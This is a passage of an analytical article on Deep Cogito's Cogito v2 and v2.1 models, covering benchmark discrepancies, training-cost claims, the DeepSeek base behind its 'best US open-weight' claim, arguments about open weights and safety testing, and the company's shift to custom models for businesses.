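AIM Research applied the 75-day figure to the 70B model alone, though Deep Cogito had given it for the whole family. TechRound put the team at fewer than 20 engineers, while the launch post mentions only "a small team". TechRound also cited the post for the company's use of rented processors. The post doesn't mention this, though the company did thank two firms that rent out processors. Some of TechRound's scores also differ from VentureBeat's. TechRound gave the 70B model 90.7% on MMLU, a point lower than VentureBeat did, and gave the 8B model the HellaSwag score that VentureBeat listed for the 3B.

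### The mission and its risks

The press paid little attention to Deep Cogito's aim of general superintelligence. SiliconANGLE and TechRound left it out of their launch stories, while VentureBeat and Digital Watch each gave it about a sentence. ETCentric included a short passage on AlphaGo and the company's reasoning. Only AIM Research built its story around that aim, in an admiring article that ended by suggesting the work could bring general superintelligence a step closer.

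Neither the launch post nor any of these reports discussed what might go wrong if the company succeeded. VentureBeat came closest, reporting the company's pursuit of superintelligence alongside its promise that "All models we create will be open sourced." It did not ask whether the promise would still hold for a model smarter than its makers, even though a developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

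## Later models, openness and the turn to business customers

Deep Cogito released Cogito v2 on 31 July 2025 and Cogito v2.1 on 19 November 2025. By August 2026 it was also selling a service for training customers' own models.

### Training the reasoning back into the model

Cogito v2 came in four sizes, with 70, 109, 405 and 671 billion parameters. According to the model names Willison listed on the day of release, the three smaller models were based on Llama and the largest on DeepSeek.

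Deep Cogito argued that other developers had improved their reasoning models mainly by letting them write for longer. That gives a model more chances to find the right approach, but doesn't make it better at choosing one. The company wanted its models to "directly guess the results of running reasoning", so that they would start closer to the answer.

Deep Cogito used two training recipes. For the three Llama models, it concentrated on direct mode, using the models' reasoning to improve their immediate answers. For the 671B model, it tried to improve both modes, and graded the reasoning chain as well as the answer. Training usually rewards reasoning models only for the final answer, so a correct ten-line solution earns the same reward as a correct three-page solution with two dead ends. Grading the chain as well can favour the shorter solution. Deep Cogito has not published how it grades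 the steps.

VentureBeat described an example from the company's tests, in which a user asks whether a train travelling at 80 mph can cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. The 671B model used fewer than 100 tokens to work out that it can't, while DeepSeek R1 used more than 200.

Deep Cogito reported that its 671B model matched the overall benchmark performance of R1 0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The post's opening summary and Arora on X both called the comparison model "Deepseek R1", without the update's number. The difference matters because R1 0528 produces much longer chains than the original R1.

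DeepSeek had trained R1 and its direct-answering model V3 from the same base that Deep Cogito used, so the comparison mainly reflects differences in post-training. By Deep Cogito's own figures, the small start-up's model performed about as well as DeepSeek's while producing less text. Deep Cogito acknowledged that its model still trailed closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, "albeit not by a lot", and added that the closed models may be stronger than their benchmark scores indicated.

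The company also noticed that a v2 model could reason about images, although Deep Cogito's training data contained none. Given photographs of a duck and a lion, the model compared them in a written reasoning chain. The base model could already interpret images, so the new ability was applying written reasoning to them. This is probably the closest the company has come to the unforeseen capabilities in its definition of general superintelligence, but it is a modest example, and the company did not test it on any visual benchmark.

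### What the $3.5 million paid for

Deep Cogito put the cost of training "all 8 Cogito models" at under $3.5 million. By then it had released nine models in eight sizes, since both generations included a 70B model. The company said the figure covered all costs, including data and experiments, but did not mention salaries.

The figure also leaves out what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek spent on the base models. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry. Agarwal compares the $3.5 million with the $10 billion that "everyone agreed" a frontier model required, and VentureBeat compared it with reported costs of over $100 million for some of OpenAI's models. Neither comparison is like for like, because OpenAI has to pay for its own base models. It would be more useful to compare the figure with what other developers spend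 on post-training.

The figure also predates v2.1, although the hosting company Together AI repeats it for the entire model family on its page *Cogito v2.1 671B*.

Deep Cogito wrote that it had not yet given these models the computation that post-training usually takes. So v2 is decent evidence that a good base model can become a capable assistant with less post-training computation than usual, but it doesn't show whether the method keeps working with much more computing power, as the company's plan for superintelligence requires.

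### One good round or many

The company called v2 a "strong proof of concept for self-improvement", but a finished model's score can't establish that. A model that gains 15 points in one round of training and then stalls ends with the same score as one that gains five points in each of three rounds, but only the second gives any reason to expect a gain from a fourth round.

To tell them apart, researchers would need to start from one base model, run the loop several times and test the model after each round on questions outside the training data. They would also need a control, such as the same base model given a single round of post-training with the same total computation. If the looped model's lead over the control grew with each round, that would be good evidence of repeated self-improvement. Deep Cogito has published no such results for its first models or later ones.

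The largest v2 model was built on a DeepSeek base model much bigger than the base of any v1 model, so DeepSeek deserves much of the credit for its higher scores. VentureBeat described Arora's roadmap as "hill climbing", in which each model becomes a stepping stone for the next. But Deep Cogito wrote in a footnote to *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) that it had forked the DeepSeek base model and post-trained it, "similar to Cogito v2". Taken literally, this means that v2.1 started again from the same base rather than from v2, though the company could still have used v2 to generate training data for it.

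Public evidence is better for the weaker claim that published models have ability left to bring out. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that the American company Cognition trained from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The new model scored 42.3% on Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the company did the same with the much larger Kimi K3 in September 2026 and gained five or six points on many benchmarks. These results fit Agarwal's view that most post-trained models are "badly under-elicited". They don't show that a model can keep improving itself, and both are in coding, where tests can check much of the work.

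### An American model with a Chinese base

Deep Cogito introduced v2.1 as "the best open-weight LLM by a US company". The main objection to this claim is that v2.1 is a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, as The Decoder reported.

The company did disclose this in the footnote mentioned above, which gives the base as DeepSeek's open-licensed model "from November 2024". The Decoder guessed that this was R1-Lite, because DeepSeek did not release V3-Base until December. V3-Base is much more likely, because the European Open Source AI Index lists it as the base and v2.1 has the same dimensions as V3. *Cogito v2.1*, a page by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the model at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time.

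But the disclosure had become less prominent since July. The v2 model had "deepseek" in its name, but v2.1 does not. The text of the v2.1 model card (the description published with a model's weights) doesn't mention DeepSeek either, at least in the copy published as Unsloth's *Cogito v2.1*. Cognition, by contrast, named Kimi K3 in the main text of its announcement and printed Kimi's scores next to its own, so readers could see what Cognition's training had added.

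"By a US company" accurately describes who released the model. But the label is misleading for some customers, who want an American model because they don't trust a Chinese developer's choice of training data, since nearly all of that data went into DeepSeek's base model. Agarwal himself writes that it matters where frontier models are built, and DeepSeek built most of v2.1 in China.

The claim that v2.1 was the "best" is also doubtful. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis had rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the leading American open-weight model. OpenAI reported that its model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the launch figure for v2.1 was 77.7%. OpenAI's model also uses only about 5 billion parameters at a time. One benchmark can't settle the ranking, but this result clearly counts against the claim that v2.1 was ahead.

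### How v2.1 scored outside the company

Deep Cogito's best evidence for v2.1 was that the model used few tokens. The Decoder reported that it averaged 4,894 tokens per question across the company's benchmarks, the fewest of any model Deep Cogito chose to include in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most, at 9,178.

Artificial Analysis ran its own capability tests on Cogito v2.1. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* lists the results beside those of a smaller Alibaba model released two months earlier. The launch figures below are from Together AI's page.

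| Benchmark | v2.1 at launch | v2.1, independent | Qwen3 Next 80B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 68.8% | 78.4% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 46.3% | 60.7% |
| Long-context reasoning | – | 21.7% | 60.3% |

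The two sets of figures for v2.1 agree closely on science and general knowledge but differ by almost 17 points in mathematics, or about five of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Deep Cogito averaged its results over 32 attempts at each problem, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Different limits on reasoning length might account for the gap, but nobody has published an explanation.

The long-context score may matter more to businesses, which often want a model to work through long documents. LLMBase labels this test "code review", but Opper AI's *Cogito v2.1* lists the same score under long-context reasoning. Despite its short reasoning chains, v2.1 is not especially quick. According to LLMBase, it takes about 27 seconds to begin its answer, compared with 13 for the Qwen model.

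Version 2.1 was still Deep Cogito's newest model when SiliconANGLE covered the funding round in August 2026, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December. Open-weight models improved considerably in the meantime. The three leading ones in April 2026, all Chinese, scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Version 2.1 had scored 11%. On a hard set of command-line tasks, the same three models scored 43% to 46%, compared with about 16% for version 2.1.

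In August 2026 Willison wrote about a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored within a point of DeepSeek's newest 1.7-trillion-parameter model on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Arora's 2024 bet on small models was right, though the evidence here came from Alibaba.

The index has no current score for v2.1, and Artificial Analysis lists no public service that offers the model. v2.1 has probably fallen well behind, judging roughly by the score of its American rival from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*, that rival scores 12 on a September 2026 version of the index, compared with 51 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

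### Arora's case for open models

Agarwal writes that Deep Cogito publishes its models partly to attract users and partly because Arora thinks people should be able to inspect frontier models. By Agarwal's account, Arora believes that human oversight will soon be insufficient, because once models are much smarter than their supervisors, alignment methods that depend on human judgement will generalise "in ways nobody can inspect".

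Arora doesn't seem to have published this argument himself. In its July 2025 post, Deep Cogito repeated its promise to open-source every model but did not explain why.

Open weights let outsiders run tests that the developer didn't choose, as the Munich researchers did with the v1 models, and study what happens inside the network. Deep Cogito also released version 2.1 under the MIT licence, which has no limit on users, unlike the Llama licence on some of the earlier models. But the full model is hard to run, because it takes up about 1.3 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors.

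The trouble with the argument is that nobody can simply read off from a model's billions of weights what it has learned or how it will behave. If human judgement is too weak to supervise a model, publishing the weights doesn't fix that. People would need much better tools for interpreting models. Openness helps by letting more researchers work on such tools, but the tools might not be ready in time.

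The argument is also about how training generalises, and to investigate that, outsiders would want to know what the training was. Weights reveal little about it. Besides the missing post-training data and code, the European Open Source AI Index found no peer-reviewed paper for v2.1 and no datasheet, which would document the data. The base model's data is also undocumented apart from its size and its languages, Chinese and English. (The entry wrongly describes Deep Cogito as Snowflake, another company, but it has the right model.)

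A developer also can't withdraw published weights when someone finds a dangerous flaw, and anyone with the right skills can try to train away the model's safeguards. One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the base model's training data, so that there is less for anyone to recover. The Hugging Face page for *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a model from a research project on this technique, invites others to attack the project's models, partly because the field has no standard benchmarks for resistance to tampering. Deep Cogito could not easily adopt this defence, because other companies choose the data for its base models.

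This would matter a great deal for a superintelligent model, which Deep Cogito's promise also covers, but it matters little for v2.1, which is weaker than many models that anyone can download.

The company does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of any of its models. The v2.1 model card calls IDA an "alignment strategy for superintelligence", but the rest is about capabilities and how to run the model. Other developers of open models do more. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports safety tests of two models in ordinary chat, although OpenAI made them to classify content, because people can use an open model in ways that its developer didn't intend. Deep Cogito may have run tests privately, but if it makes its models open so that outsiders can inspect them, it should publish the results.

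### Custom models for businesses

In November 2025 Deep Cogito described itself on its hiring page as "dedicated to developing open source general superintelligence". By August 2026 Agarwal's firm was calling it a "post-training research lab" focused on reinforcement learning and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself. Neither his essay nor SiliconANGLE's report on the funding round described superintelligence as the company's goal.

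That shows a change of emphasis but not much more, since the newer descriptions come from an investor and a reporter, and self-improvement was always the company's proposed route to superintelligence.

Deep Cogito's business has changed more clearly. The company now makes money from its platform for training custom models, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Agarwal, the cybersecurity company Zscaler wanted its own products and measures of success trained into the model's weights, not just light customisation of a frontier model.

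Such models are hard to reconcile with the promise to open-source everything. A security company has good reasons not to publish a model trained on its internal data, since attackers might extract some of that data or learn which threats the model misses. Deep Cogito could reply that its customers create these models, or that the promise applied only to the Cogito series, which it plans to continue with new open releases. It does not seem to have addressed the question publicly.

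The work could still help with the original aim. In areas without clear right answers, IDA lacks an outside check on which answers are better, and a customer's records of what succeeded and failed can provide one. But a model that improves on Zscaler's measures won't necessarily improve at anything else.

Deep Cogito will have plenty of competition. *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen*, from the research firm Forrester, lists companies that have released their own post-trained models over the past year, including Thomson Reuters, the legal AI company Harvey and the insurer Travelers. Forrester attributes the trend to better open-weight models and better post-training tools. Both should bring Deep Cogito customers, but they also make it easier for those customers to post-train models themselves.

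The company also has far less money than other start-ups working on self-improving AI. Its total outside funding is roughly a twelfth of what Recursive Superintelligence raised in a single round, and a twentieth of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in one. Cheap post-training makes up for some of that. But Kimi K3, the base model Cognition used in September, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as v2.1, and larger models cost more to train and run. Deep Cogito's new funding has to cover those costs, a bigger research team and the expansion of its enterprise business.
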